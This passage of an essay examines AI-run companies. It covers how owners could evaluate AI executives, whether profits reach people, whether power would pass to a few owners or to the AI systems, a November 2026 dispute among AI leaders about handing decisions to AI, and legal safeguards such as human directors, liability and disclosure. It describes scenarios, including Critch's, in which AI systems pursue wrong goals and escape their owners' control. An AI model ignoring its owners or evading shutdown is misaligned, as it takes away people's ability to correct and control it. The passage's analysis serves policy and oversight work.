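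Owners also need to know when to use their power. Suppose an AI chief executive earns $10,000 a month less than a good one would, and monthly profit typically varies by $30,000 because of luck. Owners would need about three years of results before the shortfall was twice the random variation in average monthly profit. Shareholders have the same problem with human executives, whom they also judge largely by results.

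In one respect, an AI executive is easier to evaluate than a human one, because a company can try two at once. If a chain with 100 similar shops let one model run half of them and a second model run the rest, it could detect the same difference in about two months, provided luck affected each shop separately. This works because copies of a model can manage 50 shops at once in nearly the same way, which a person can't do.

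Comparing profits would not reveal how an executive had earned them. The coffee roasters that planned to trade at $1,000 a kilogram would have looked successful to an owner who checked only their revenue. Owners would need independent auditors, who would probably need help from a different AI system because people could not read everything a large AI-run firm produced. The owners would then have to decide how far to trust the second system.

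### Whether profits still reach people

Suppose a firm collects $100, pays $60 in wages and $30 for everything else, and keeps $10 as profit. An AI chief executive replaces $50 of the wages with $10 of computing, which lowers total costs from $90 to $50. If the price stays the same, shareholders receive $50 instead of $10. If competition brings profit back down to $10, customers pay $60 instead of $100.

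People receive the gains in both cases, but not necessarily the people who lost wages. Somebody who owned no shares and could not find another job might be unable to afford even the cheaper product. Governments could tax the profits or own some of the shares. Norway invests its oil revenue in a national fund, and Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its own. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might do neither. Many oil-rich states give their citizens little say in government.

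At the end of Critch's story, profits bypass people altogether. A firm would keep its profits from people indefinitely only if its owners had lost the power to replace its directors or if, like one of Bayern's memberless companies, it had no owners. A firm can grow for years by selling only to other firms, as steelmakers do, but its shareholders expect it to pay them eventually. They generally cannot order a dividend, but they can replace directors who refuse to pay one.

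Critch's scenario depends on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, as well as on competition that discourages owners from stopping to check. An AI chief executive that tried to serve its shareholders would pay them or invest on their behalf, however hard its rivals competed. The companies in his scenario instead follow goals that early training gave their software and that nobody fully understands.

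### A few owners or the AI systems

When people lose control of AI-run firms, power could pass to a small group of owners or to the AI systems themselves. An owner with an obedient AI chief executive would have more power than most owners have today. An AI-only firm has no employees who could refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

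Voting power at some AI developers is already concentrated. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. An independent trust can appoint most of the directors, so the founders do not have complete control. If Anthropic handed its management to Claude and Claude obeyed the board, a few people would direct the company and need very little cooperation from anyone else.

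The AI systems would hold the power if they could ignore their owners and nobody could replace them. This can be distinguished from control by too few owners by asking who can change the system's goals, who can switch it off and who receives the money. If the answer is a small family, too few owners are in control. If the family owns every share but cannot change the system's goals, switch it off or collect the money, the AI system controls the company. The developer that trained the system might also be able to change its goals, which would give power to a supplier instead.

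The remedies can conflict. An AI chief executive that always obeys its owner is less likely to escape human control, but it is also more useful to an owner who wants to break the law. One that refuses illegal orders protects the public, but it must have some ability to disobey.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument for doing so is that when an AI system is reliably better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide leads to more deaths.

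Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had been criticising the idea of handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Thirteen months earlier, he had hoped that OpenAI would be the first big company with an AI chief executive. Altman's two positions are compatible if a human board keeps real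 control, but the board would find it hard to overrule an AI system that ran OpenAI much better than he did.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Amodei also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including letting it develop more powerful systems by itself.

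In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. All the companies involved had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the week before and by 25 November had fallen below their initial price.

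An AI chief executive falls between Amodei's two categories. Designing a drug is a task, but deciding which diseases a company studies, whom it employs and what it charges affects people who never agreed to let an AI system decide. Companies are not democracies now, so putting an AI system in charge of one need not take a decision away from voters. But if AI systems ran most large companies, they would decide much of what happens in the economy, even if humans still ran every government.

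Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that the AI industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people accepted this because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

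OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Critch argues that competition makes each company give up human control. Both could be right, since a market with 50 AI-run firms might have no dominant company and no firm that a person really directs.

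### Comparing the safeguards

Five kinds of rule could help keep people in control, and they address different problems.

| Safeguard | AI system that ignores its owners | Company with no human members | Too much power for a few owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human directors | Helps if they can check its work | Prevents it if the rule covers LLCs | Little effect |
| Liability | Gives owners a reason to supervise | Weak without insurance | Deters some abuses |
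| Limits on authority | Restricts what it can do alone | Needs an outside enforcer | Helps only if owners cannot lift them |
| Disclosure | Helps outsiders notice | Reveals that nobody is in charge | Reveals who is in charge |
| Ownership rules | Little effect | Can prohibit it | Can limit votes or shareholdings |

Requiring human directors is the simplest rule, because Delaware and Britain already have versions of it. Extending it to LLCs would close the route that Bayern describes. But the rule would achieve little if one person could sit on a thousand boards and approve whatever the AI systems proposed. Legislators could limit how many boards a person may sit on, or require directors to show that they had examined certain decisions themselves.

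Liability leaves companies free to decide how much supervision they need, but it works only on firms with assets to lose. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of having to pay $50 million for an illegal scheme. For a large company, the expected loss is $10 million. For the owners of a company with only $1 million in assets, it is $200,000, because the company would go bankrupt before it could pay more. In *Looking back from 2041*, small software suppliers exploit this by selling unscrupulous AI systems until a lawsuit ruins the supplier. Compulsory insurance would make such schemes more expensive, since an insurer would charge more to cover a badly supervised AI system. Delaware already lets companies use a bond to protect themselves against disloyal officers or agents.

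Limits on an AI system's authority apply before any damage occurs. Skyfall sets such limits privately, through a policy engine that asks the owner to approve some of its AI system's actions. Company law also sets limits, since a merger normally needs approval from directors and shareholders. A new law could require approval for other decisions, such as mass dismissals or changes to the AI system's own goals. European data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Legal limits would slow every company in a market equally, so no firm would lose customers by obeying them unless its rivals operated under weaker rules elsewhere.

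Disclosure takes little effort and would make the other safeguards easier to enforce. LLC operating agreements are usually private, so a customer or regulator may have no way of knowing that an AI system controls a company. Davis suggests requiring companies to reveal their owners and directors. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule that would have required them to report the people who ultimately own or control them.

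Davis also proposes barring non-human entities from owning companies. Taken literally, this would stop pension funds from buying shares and companies from having subsidiaries. A more practical rule would require every chain of ownership to end with identifiable people. Bayern's two LLCs that own each other would fail this test because their ownership is circular. The rule would still let one person own a thousand AI-run firms, so governments that wanted to spread power more widely would also need to limit voting rights or the size of shareholdings.

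A company could still look for a country with weaker rules. In the 2041 story, two small countries drop the requirement for human directors. But a government can regulate foreign companies that do business on its territory. It could forbid its banks to open accounts for any company that does not name a person with the power to stop its AI system, so a firm that wanted customers there would have to name such a person.
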